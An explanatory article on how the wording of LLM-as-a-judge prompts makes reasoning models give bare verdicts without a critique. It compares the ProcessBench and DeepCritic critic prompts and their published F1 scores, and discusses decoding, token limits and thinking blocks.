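# Judging prompts that make reasoning models give a verdict without reasoning, and how to write prompts that prevent it

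## How a model judges, and the two places where its reasoning can appear

Grading a language model's output by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another language model, called the judge. The judge receives a prompt containing a task, one or more pieces of work and instructions for assessing them. It returns a verdict, which is the label, score, preference or error location that the evaluation counts. Developers use judges to compare models on benchmarks, to pick the best of several answers and to supply the reward in training. The prompt is usually a template with fixed wording into which a program inserts each item, so a flaw in the wording can affect every verdict in the run.

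A critic is a judge with a narrower job. It gets a worked solution, usually split into numbered steps, and has to find the errors in it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, a project that trained critics for mathematics, write the full output of a critic as a sequence:

c₁, j₁, …, cₖ, jₖ, a

Here cᵢ is the written critique of step i, and jᵢ is the judgement that follows it, 1 for correct or −1 for incorrect. The critic stops at the first step it judges incorrect. The verdict is the last item, a, which is the number of that step, or −1 if every step passed. A scoring program reads only a, so it would give the same credit to a model that printed nothing else.

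### The forms a verdict takes

The simplest verdict is yes or no. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a 2026 study, the judge sees a question and a response and must say whether the response gives the correct answer. The prompt asks for one word, and the experimenters cap the output at 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The scoring template in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists four qualities to consider, including accuracy and clarity, then requires a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. A sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires a score from 1 to 10, but puts a line for step-by-step analysis above the line for the score. The same guide has a preference template, in which the judge compares two responses and names the better one, again after an analysis. Some preference prompts allow a tie,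 and some evaluators add a reference answer for the judge to compare against.

The last form is the index of the first wrong step. It began in mathematics but is now used elsewhere. For example, *GPRM* (2026) includes a benchmark on which the model must find the earliest critical error in the record of an AI agent's work, such as shopping on a simulated website.

These forms differ in how often a judge can be right without looking at the work. On a balanced set of yes-or-no items, a coin flip is right half the time. A flawed solution with eight steps has nine possible answers, counting −1, and only one is right. Index verdicts are therefore harder to get right by luck, except that a judge that always answers −1 will be right on every correct solution. The scoring rule described below exists largely to deal with that strategy.

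### Thinking block and critique

A judge can reason in two places. It can write a critique in its visible reply before it states the verdict. If it is a reasoning model, it can also reason in a thinking block, a separate section that it writes before the visible reply. Either kind of reasoning can appear without the other.

| Thinking block | Critique before the verdict, in the visible reply | What came before the verdict |
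|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Yes | Reasoning in both places |
| Substantial | No | Reasoning in the thinking block only; the reply may be a bare "yes" |
| None, or trivial | Yes | A visible critique only |
| None, or trivial | No | Nothing: this is a direct verdict |

An explanation written after the verdict can't have contributed to it, so a reply that opens with "no" and then gives three paragraphs of reasons belongs in the second or fourth row.

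Telling the second row from the fourth is difficult because providers often hide the thinking block. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, typically put it between a pair of tags, where the user can read it. Commercial services return less. OpenAI's API does not return the reasoning text, though OpenAI bills for the reasoning tokens and reports how many there were. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that users get a summary at most, and that newer Claude models return a thinking block with an empty text field by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini returns only the final output by default, and a requested summary can come back empty.

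*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompt settings. On average, the model used between 1,700 and 3,500 billed tokens per case on hidden reasoning, compared with 1,000 to 1,300 for the visible assessment. The summary of the hidden reasoning was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, depending on the setting, even though the model had reasoned in those cases too. A model that answers only "yes" may likewise have produced several pages of hidden reasoning first.

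Switching thinking on doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. In the adaptive mode that Claude models now use, the model may skip thinking on a request it treats as simple, and Anthropic notes that the response then contains no thinking block. When there is a block, it may be very short. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models with a light thinking setting turned on. Average reasoning per call ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B. Thirty-three tokens is a sentence or two, which may be enough for some moral questions but seems too little to check a ten-step proof. The table therefore specifies a substantial block. There is no agreed threshold, and a sensible one would depend on the length of the work being judged.

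The third row covers models with their thinking mode switched off and models that have no thinking mode, which include most of the judges in studies from 2024. Alibaba's Qwen team also publishes a version of Qwen3 that never writes a thinking block. For any given model, it is unclear whether switching the mode off removes the reasoning or just moves it into the reply. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) tests this on three sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking what visible text appears before the answer in each mode.

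This makes experiments harder to interpret. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small Qwen3 models on the same judging prompts with thinking on and off. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) changed the prompt instead. Its judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before the verdict, but in a comparison run the prompt told them to give the verdict directly. Both designs are reasonable, but neither change alone guarantees a direct verdict, because a judge with thinking off may still write a critique in its reply, and a reasoning model that skips the critique may still produce a full thinking block.

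The yes-or-no prompt from *Justified or Just Convincing?* shows how the two combine. The experimenters sent it to GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first is not a reasoning model, and the documentation for the other two says thinking is off by default. A 30-token cap also left hardly any room for reasoning, so these were almost certainly direct verdicts. If someone lifted the cap and sent the same prompt to Claude Fable 5.2, on which users cannot turn thinking off, the same one-word reply could follow a long thinking block. In the study's two-turn version, the judge first reasoned step by step for up to 256 tokens, and a second message then asked for the single word. That version moves the same three judges from the fourth row to the third.

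### ProcessBench and its F1 score

Yang and colleagues took their scoring rule, and the basis of their evaluation prompt, from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that the Qwen team released in December 2024. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve open-weight models wrote for mathematics problems. The problems come from four existing datasets. GSM8K covers grade-school arithmetic, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to Olympiad level. For each solution, the critic must return the index of the earliest step that contains an error, counting from 0, or −1 if there is no error.

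One item asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution correctly states that the cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Step 2 uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the right-hand side needs a minus sign. The expert label is 2. The paper prints a critique of this solution by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. The model works through the paragraphs in order, tests the identity with θ = 30°, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and only then gives the answer 2.

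The benchmark task is to find the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. A step that applies valid algebra to a wrong number is correct in one sense and wrong in another. The definition of an error includes calculation mistakes, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications.

The labels come from annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training who had access to the reference solutions. Three annotators examined each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added more, up to five, until three gave the same answer. The team dropped the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels on the harder problems may be wrong, and that the discarded solutions may have been the most difficult ones.

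Of the 3,400 solutions, 2,221 contain an error. A critic can't reliably identify these by checking only the final answer, because 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer still had a faulty step, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K. A critic has to check the steps to do well on the hard problems.

For scoring, the benchmark computes accuracy separately on the flawed solutions and on the correct ones, and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

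F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on correct) ÷ (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on correct)

This F1 differs from the usual F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this version to report its ProcessBench results.

For a worked example, take the results of Yang and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without a thinking mode. They tested it on PRM800K, a separate dataset with human labels for each step, and scored it by the ProcessBench rule. The test set has 2,078 flawed solutions and 586 correct ones. The model found the right step in 15.2% of the flawed solutions and passed 81.7% of the correct ones:

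F1 = 2 × 15.2 × 81.7 ÷ (15.2 + 81.7) = 2,483.7 ÷ 96.9 = 25.6

The ordinary average of the two accuracies would be about 48. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so it penalises a judge that approves nearly everything. If the model had passed every correct solution, its F1 would have risen only to 26.4, while ten more points of accuracy on the flawed solutions would have raised it to 38.5. A judge that always answered −1 would score zero, even though it would be right on 193 of the 400 items in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench.

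The original ProcessBench results include a purer case of over-approval. On the GSM8K part, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed 100% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 7.7% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 14.3. Over-rejection also lowers the F1. On the same items, Qwen2-7B-Instruct located the error in 40.6% of the flawed solutions but passed only 4.7% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 8.4. Because two judges with similarly poor F1 scores can fail in opposite ways, it helps to read both accuracies alongside the F1.

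A critic can score low on flawed solutions without approving them, because it gets credit only for naming the exact step where the error occurs. The 84.8% that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct missed on PRM800K includes solutions in which it reported an error at the wrong step. A numbering mistake by the evaluator would also make a judge look lenient. ProcessBench counts steps from 0, while the prompt that Yang and colleagues used counts from 1. A program that mixed up the two would mark correctly located errors as wrong but leave every −1 unchanged.

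A judge can also be lenient after writing a critique. The prompt that produced the 25.6 asked for a critique of each step. Yang and colleagues print a sample of what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about a solution whose second step includes the false claim that two numbers must both be divisible by 4. The model repeats the claim in its critique and calls the reasoning correct.

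## A recorded case: one benchmark prompt and its rewrite

In the DeepCritic paper of May 2025, Yang and colleagues tested their critics on ProcessBench but did not use its prompt. They report in an appendix that the original prompt made the model "tend to directly generate the judgment results without the reasoning process". They wrote a new prompt based on the old one and used it for every critic in the paper. This is probably the clearest published case of a team dropping a judging prompt because it led to direct verdicts. Both prompts are public, so readers can compare them.

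### The two prompts

Both prompts introduce a math problem and a solution, then insert the item. The instructions that follow are different.

| Instruction | ProcessBench prompt | DeepCritic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering | Paragraphs in numbered tags, counted from 0 | Steps labelled "Step i:", counted from 1 |
| Task | "review and critique the solution paragraph by paragraph" | Identify the earliest step with an error, or confirm that all steps are correct |
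| Writing the critique | No separate instruction | "first review and generate a critique for each step" |
| If a step has an error | Return its index | Stop the critique and return its index |
| If a step has no error | No instruction | Go on to the next step |
| If no step has an error | Return −1 | Return −1 |
| Final answer | Put the index in a box | "Finally", put the index in a box |

The box is a LaTeX command that makes the verdict easy for a scoring program to find.

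The prompt by Zheng and colleagues asks for a critique, but only with a verb in the task description. The next sentence goes straight from identifying an error to returning an index, and the prompt specifies no other output. A model that replied with only a boxed 3 would meet every formatting requirement.

The rewrite requires the model to generate a critique, and the words "first", "after" and "finally" put it before the verdict. The rewrite also describes the whole procedure, including what to do when a step is fine. But it sets no minimum length and doesn't specify what a critique should contain, so the model could comply by writing one line per step calling the step correct. The prompts that Yang and colleagues used to generate training data were stricter, with a fixed layout that put a critique field above a judgement field, and an instruction to reason critically before the final judgement.

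*Critic-CoT* (2024), which came out four months before ProcessBench, already used critique-first wording. Its critic prompt included the rule that reasoning "should precede any claims or conclusions". It also required the critic to end its evaluation of each step with a fixed sentence declaring the step correct or incorrect, and prohibited phrases like "partially correct".

Besides asking for a written critique, Yang and colleagues changed the numbering and the tags, and mentioned approval in the opening description of the task. In the original, −1 appears only after the instructions for handling an error. So even a clean comparison of the two prompts would not show that putting critique first made the difference. To test that, an experimenter would have to add the critique instruction to the original and change nothing else.

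### What the DeepCritic note leaves out

Yang and colleagues refer to "the model" without naming it, so the remark could apply to any of the models they evaluated. Seven were existing models with no thinking mode, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families. Two were reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model, and three were the team's own critics. The most likely is perhaps Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they later trained, but that is a guess.

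They also give no sample reply and no score for any model under both prompts. They don't report how often the models gave a direct verdict, so "tend to" could mean nine replies in ten or two in ten.

It is also unclear what a missing "reasoning process" means in the note. If one of the DeepSeek models replied with only an index, it may still have written a long thinking block first, so the note is weak evidence that the original prompt stops reasoning models from reasoning.

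One of those reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had the opposite problem elsewhere in the same paper. When Yang and colleagues used critiques to help another model revise its solutions, they added instructions to stop at the first error and not to produce the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B frequently continued past the first error and worked out the correct answer anyway.

ProcessBench also contains a counterexample. The original prompt produced QwQ-32B-Preview's paragraph-by-paragraph critique of the cosine problem, described above. This reply shows that the prompt can produce the intended behaviour, but not how often it does, because Zheng and colleagues chose the reply as an illustration.

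The scores of the strongest models support the same conclusion. With the original prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini located the error in 74.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed 95.1% of the correct MATH solutions. A model probably could not do that on Olympiad problems without reasoning, even if the reasoning was hidden from the user. The original prompt may mostly be a problem for models with no thinking mode, but neither paper tests this.

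### The published scores

Many of the same models appear in both papers, and the table below gives the F1 scores of two of them. The means cover only the four parts of ProcessBench. The averages that Yang and colleagues publish also include two other test sets, so they aren't comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues.

| Model | Prompt and decoding | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Mean |
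|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original, majority of eight | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original, greedy | 23.3 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewrite, one sample | 23.8 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | Original, greedy | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | Rewrite, one sample | 72.1 | 57.3 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 58.3 |

Zheng and colleagues give the majority-of-eight figures for Llama in their main results. By those figures, the original prompt looks far worse than the rewrite, which raises Llama's score on Omni-MATH from 1.6 to 17.2. But GPT-4o's score with the rewrite is about seven points lower on GSM8K, six points lower on MATH and nearly the same on the other two parts.

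The two teams generated their verdicts differently. For the open-weight models in their main results, Zheng and colleagues had each model judge every solution eight times and took the most common verdict (majority voting). For GPT-4o they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Yang and colleagues took one reply per solution, sampled at temperature 0.6, which allows some randomness. The teams may also have used different versions of GPT-4o, since Zheng and colleagues used the one from August 2024 and Yang and colleagues don't specify theirs.

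The decoding method can change scores a great deal, even with the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues also report greedy results for the open-weight models. QwQ-32B-Preview has a mean F1 of 71.5 with voting and 49.1 with greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B does worse with voting, with a mean of 5.1 compared with 14.1 for greedy decoding.

The greedy results are more comparable to the DeepCritic figures, because both come from one reply per solution. In this comparison, the Llama gap on GSM8K disappears. Judging by the percentages, each run located 76 of the 207 errors, and the runs accepted 33 and 34 of the 193 correct solutions. Gaps of five to ten points remain on the three harder parts of the benchmark.

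Here are the mean F1 scores for every critic that both teams tested, using the greedy results for the original prompt. The last four rows are process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution and don't use a judging prompt.

| Model | ProcessBench paper | DeepCritic paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1 | 19.6 | +5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.2 | 49.5 | +5.3 |
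| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 43.1 | 43.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.3 | 16.2 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 58.3 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 32.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 52.4 | −6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (no prompt) | 56.5 | 57.0 | +0.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B (no prompt) | 28.4 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B (no prompt) | 26.6 | 25.2 | −1.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (no prompt) | 31.5 | 28.0 | −3.5 |

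The rewrite clearly raised scores only for the two Llama models. If the original prompt had stopped all of these critics from reasoning, and reasoning helped them, most of the scores should have risen. The other models may have been reasoning anyway, or reasoning may not have helped them much.

The process reward models serve as a rough control. The change of prompt can't have affected them, yet Math-Shepherd's mean differs by 3.5 points between the papers, and its Omni-MATH score fell from 23.8 to 16.3. These differences must have another cause, such as how each team's program formatted the steps or converted scores into verdicts. A gap as large as GPT-4o's could therefore arise without a change of prompt.

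### A larger difference behind the F1 scores

The separate accuracies on flawed and correct solutions differ much more than the F1 scores do. On OlympiadBench, again with greedy decoding for the original prompt, they were as follows:

| Model | Errors located, original | Errors located, rewrite | Correct solutions passed, original | Correct solutions passed, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1% | 20.4% | 5.6% | 16.5% |
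| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.8% | 29.5% | 32.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.4% | 15.0% | 46.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.7% | 26.9% | 88.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.4% | 4.8% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 17.2% | 16.8% | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 35.3% | 58.4% | 88.4% |

All seven critics passed more correct solutions in the DeepCritic run, and six of them located fewer errors. The results are similar on the other parts of the benchmark. Across all 28 comparisons (seven critics on four parts), the DeepCritic run has higher accuracy on correct solutions in 26 and lower accuracy on flawed solutions in 21. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o located 45.2% of the errors and passed 65.6% of the correct solutions in one run, and located 39.2% and passed 83.8% in the other. Its scores for the two runs were still almost identical, at 53.5 and 53.4.

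For the process reward models, accuracy on correct solutions differs by at most eight points between the papers. Some of the critics' shifts are four or five times as large, so small differences in processing probably don't explain them. Decoding is harder to rule out, because with the original prompt, switching from greedy decoding to majority voting cut the share of correct GSM8K solutions that Qwen2.5-7B marked as correct from 66.3% to 33.2%.

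The closest comparison is for Qwen2.5-7B, because Yang and colleagues also ran it with a majority vote over eight responses. Both teams used the same setting for top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens from sampling. With the original prompt, the model passed 33.9% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and located 26.5% of the errors. With the rewrite, it passed 90.9% and located 16.0%. Despite these changes, the F1 score only fell from 29.7 to 27.3.

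The prompt probably caused a good part of this shift, since the model, the number of votes and the top-p setting all match. But Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, while Zheng and colleagues don't list a temperature for this model. The step format and the scoring code may also have mattered.

Invalid outputs are another possible cause, but neither paper reports how many there were. Under greedy decoding with the original prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B located none of the 207 errors on GSM8K and accepted only 20.2% of the correct solutions. A model that always named a step would probably have located a few errors by chance, so many of its replies may have contained no usable step index. With voting, the same model accepted every correct solution.

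If the prompt caused the difference, the rewrite made most of these critics more lenient. That could be an improvement for a judge that was rejecting sound work, as Llama-3.1-70B was on the harder problems. It is less desirable for a judge like Qwen2.5-7B, which approves nearly everything with the rewrite. The critiques themselves may have caused the leniency, but the rewrite's early mention of confirming that all steps are correct might also encourage approval.

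### Evidence from other teams

No published study appears to have run both prompts on the same model. The nearest independent evidence is in *Process Reward Models That Think* (April 2025), published a month before DeepCritic. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues used reasoning models, including QwQ-32B-Preview, as judges on the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts of ProcessBench, and found that changing a few words of the instruction could move F1 by as much as three or four points. Their comparison of wordings within a single project is better evidence of a prompt effect than a comparison between two papers.

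Khalifa and colleagues describe failures that involve too much reasoning. Many replies had no extractable verdict. Some models tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others got stuck in loops or ran out of tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate judgements typically took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while the number of inaccurate ones spiked at 7,000 to 8,000. Telling such a model to critique first wouldn't obviously help.

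*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the ProcessBench scoring because a critic can pick the right step and still give a poor critique. In one example, a critic correctly picked step 2 as the error in a solution to a handshake-counting problem, but then changed the answer to 22 when the true answer was 12. Under the new scoring, the critic gets credit only if it also supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution. This rewards lucky verdicts less, but it also makes the score depend on the critic's own problem-solving ability.

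In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models on this benchmark, prompting them to return the index of the wrong step or −1. Their main text reports no tendency to answer at once. They saw reasoning loops under greedy decoding on challenging tasks, and used a temperature of 0.6 to prevent them. So the problem both teams report with reasoning models on this benchmark is mostly that the models fail to stop.

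Two 2026 studies of other judging tasks made the kind of controlled comparison missing here. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests 25 judges on 880 items, each under two instructions that differ in wording but ask for the same thing. It compares how often a judge agrees with itself across the two wordings with how often it does so when given the identical prompt twice, so random variation doesn't count as a prompt effect. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect was large enough to matter in practice.

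*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) is much smaller, with two judges, 10 questions and 20 trials per question. One of its two prompts included step-by-step instructions, and verdicts under that prompt were generally less consistent, especially on borderline questions. The prompts also described the judge's role differently, so the step-by-step instructions may not be the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that asking for steps will make verdicts more consistent.

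Many evaluators may be using the original ProcessBench prompt without having chosen it, because EvalScope, an open-source evaluation toolkit, uses Zheng and colleagues' wording as its default template for the benchmark. The toolkit's documentation prints "oxed" where the template should have the LaTeX command `\boxed`, probably because Python read `\b` as a backspace character. The error may affect only the web page, but the text that reaches the model is worth checking.

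## Why wording can make a model answer at once

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, then picks a token. It can't go back and change a token it has already written, so the order of critique and verdict matters.

### The token-order explanation

Let x be the full prompt, including the work to be judged, c the critique and v the verdict. A judge that writes its critique first draws the two in this order, where the bar means "given":

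c from p(c | x), then v from p(v | x, c)

A judge that writes its verdict first draws them the other way round:

v from p(v | x), then c from p(c | x, v)

If the judge writes its critique first, the verdict depends on both the prompt and the critique. A verdict written first depends only on the prompt, and the critique that follows depends on the verdict, so it explains a label the judge has already given.

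A model that answers at once can still base its verdict on the solution, because it processes the whole prompt before writing anything. But it has to find any error without writing down intermediate results. In the cosine problem described earlier, QwQ-32B-Preview had already written out its numerical test of the false identity, so "2" was an easy continuation.

If the model writes a thinking block t before replying, it samples the verdict v from p(v | x, t), where x is the prompt, even when the reply opens with the verdict. Wording that removes the visible critique therefore does less damage when the thinking block is substantial.

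A reply can also contain two verdicts. If a judge writes "2", keeps checking and then writes "3", the second verdict depends on the text in between, but it counts only if the scoring program reads the last verdict rather than the first.

Some evaluators put the verdict first on purpose. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), an evaluation of models for analyzing the security of mobile networks, the judge prints four scores and then a short rationale. The stated aim is to keep the rationale from influencing the scores.

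### Does reasoning before the verdict improve it?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* has the most direct test. Its three judges assessed 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, with and without seeing the working. They either gave a verdict at once or reasoned briefly first. The table shows their average accuracy.

| What the judge saw | Verdict at once | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
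| Question and answer | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Question, working and answer | 84.8% | 90.8% |

As the token-order explanation predicts, accuracy rose when useful reasoning came before the verdict, whether the judge generated that reasoning or the prompt included it.

But the 30-point gain in the top row is probably inflated. The experimenters chose the 40 items so that about half of the judges' immediate verdicts on the answer alone were wrong, and almost any other method would have looked better on those items. The bottom row is also closer to a critic's job, because a critic always sees the working, and the gain there was only six points.

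*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) found, by contrast, that asking for the verdict before the critique gave the most accurate judgments in five of eight settings, compared with critique first and verdict only. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, checked medical and scientific answers against single criteria, such as whether the answer tells an unconscious person to go to hospital. The reference for accuracy was a majority vote of three stronger models.

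Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a bad critique, which then anchors its verdict. This fits the token-order explanation, under which a verdict written after a critique depends on it but isn't necessarily better. Critiques may also have been of little use for this task. The sample critiques in their prompt are one sentence long, and many of the criteria can be judged without a chain of deductions.

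In those five settings, verdict first also beat verdict only. The critique came after the verdict, so it can't have caused the difference. The cause must be the wording of the prompt or chance, or possibly, for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, a different thinking block.

### Four cues that favour an early verdict

Developers train models on many tasks, such as classification and multiple choice, where the right response is just a label. A judging prompt that resembles one of these tasks may get the same kind of response. Developers train even reasoning models on some short responses. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reports that one round of DeepSeek-R1's training used about 600,000 examples with reasoning and 200,000 without. This makes the explanation plausible, but no published experiment seems to have traced direct verdicts back to such examples.

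| Cue | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Output only" | "Output only the number of the first wrong step." | Experiments, but they changed other things too |
| Critique and answer merged in one instruction | "Check the solution and return the first wrong step." | Inferred from training |
| Examples with bare labels | "Example output: 3" | Inferred from training |
| A tight token limit | "Answer in at most ten words", or a 30-token cap set in software | Experiments, mostly on solving problems |

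The experiments behind the table measure accuracy, which is only an indirect sign of whether the judge examined the work. None of them reports a direct-verdict rate.

Some judging prompts tell the model to output only a verdict. Zhang and colleagues use an extreme version, which requires an explanation field that must stay empty and "must not contain reasoning". Milder versions are common, such as the words "Output exactly one of" in a preference template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

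The effect of such a phrase depends on the prompt's other instructions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) has two versions of a scoring prompt, and both ask for a score "without further explanation". In one, this is the only instruction about explaining. In the other, the judge must begin with a short explanation, so the phrase only stops it from adding more text after the score.

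**Merged instructions.** When a prompt combines checking and returning a result in one instruction, as the original ProcessBench prompt does, a model can treat them as one action and write only the part that the prompt gives a format for. The nearest measured case involves merging criteria instead. Zhang and colleagues had judges assess all the criteria for an answer in one call instead of separate calls, and accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria early or midway through the list. But the merged prompt still put an explanation before each verdict, so this doesn't show that merging makes a judge skip its critique.

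**Bare-label examples.** Models tend to copy an example's format, including its length. If the sample output is a single label, a model may reply with only a label, even when the instructions mention a review. A one-sentence sample critique could also encourage one-sentence critiques. Both effects are inferences, because prompts with bare examples usually also contain "output only", and nobody seems to have tested the effect of changing only the example.

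A token limit stated in the prompt may lead the model to shorten its reply. A cap set only in software isn't in the model's input, so the model may reason as usual until it is cut off, which can produce an invalid output instead of a quick verdict. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to return a whole number. On items beyond their capacity, the median correct reply used about 2,100 reasoning tokens, while the median reply with no number used about 6,400. Nearly all the replies with no number ended at the cap.

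### Direct and step-by-step judging prompts

*GRP* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2025) includes three prompts for comparing two answers. The direct prompt says that the judge "must output only" one of two labels, and its example output is a single line with the verdict. The step-by-step prompt adds "Let's think step by step" to the end of the same text, so it asks for reasoning after an instruction that seems to rule it out. The third prompt tells the judge to first write its own answer to the question, then compare both answers with it and correct their mistakes, and only then give a verdict.

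The test used 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively better. Each judge model judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Direct prompt | Procedure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 61.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8% | 57.1% |

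These models have no thinking mode, so a direct prompt could make them answer without reasoning. The paper's main experiment asked judges to pick the worse answer instead of the better one, and they also scored higher with the procedure than with the direct prompt, by 7 to 15 points.

The GPT-4o comparison is the most reliable. Claude's procedure score comes from rescoring another team's earlier results. Gemini's direct score of 47.78% matches 129 out of 270, the size of the paper's second test set, but no whole number out of 350 pairs gives that percentage. The Gemini row may therefore compare two different sets of items.

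Even for GPT-4o, the gain may not come only from reasoning before the verdict. Solving the problem first also gives the judge a reference answer, which could help more than a critique would. Song and colleagues report no separate score for the step-by-step prompt, which would have been the closest test of a small change in wording. The procedure prompt keeps both the "must output only" line and the bare example, but puts "After providing your explanation" before them. A judge can evidently score much better with those two cues present when they apply only to the end of the reply.

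### Prompt style under a token limit

Sun, Wang and colleagues tested 30 open-weight models on mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (April 2025). One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, another for a rough summary before the details, and a third for a quick answer followed by checking and revision. The models were solving problems, not judging answers, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

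The prompt warned the model that time might run out. When 25 tokens of the budget remained, the software added a message beginning "Time's Up!" and let the model finish with an answer. This worked better than cutting the reply off at the limit. The table gives the accuracy of four models on GSM8K with a budget of 150 tokens.

| Model | Answer, then check | Summary, then details | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
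| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.8% | 76.1% | 56.3% |
| Phi-4 | 88.0% | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| Sky-T1 (reasoning model) | 83.7% | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning model) | 76.7% | 72.9% | 72.3% |

With up to 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B scored 95.9% with the step-by-step prompt. Under the tight token limit, it scored almost 40 points lower because it often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The answer-first prompt did much better under that limit because the model had already given an answer. A model asked to write a critique before its verdict can run out of tokens in the same way, so adding a critique instruction without raising a low token limit may make the verdicts worse.

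The style made little difference to most of the distilled DeepSeek models. Sun and colleagues explain that these models followed the requested style in the visible reply, but always opened with a thinking block. Under a small budget, the block used up the tokens before the style could matter. The 7-billion-parameter version was an exception, scoring 49.2% with the summary-first prompt and over 65% with the other two. Sky-T1 is also a reasoning model, but its scores varied by 25 points, so prompt style can still make a large difference to some reasoning models.

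### Openings of the thinking block

With an open-weight model, a developer can write the first words of the thinking block and let the model continue from there. The model processes those words as if it had generated them, and by the token-order argument they affect everything that follows.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that the first word of a model's thinking can shorten its response. On 500 MATH problems, the 100 shortest responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged about 260 tokens and the 100 longest about 24,400. The researchers identified the words that most often opened the short responses, then forced the model to begin its thinking with one of them, "To". The model then worked through the problems briefly and directly.

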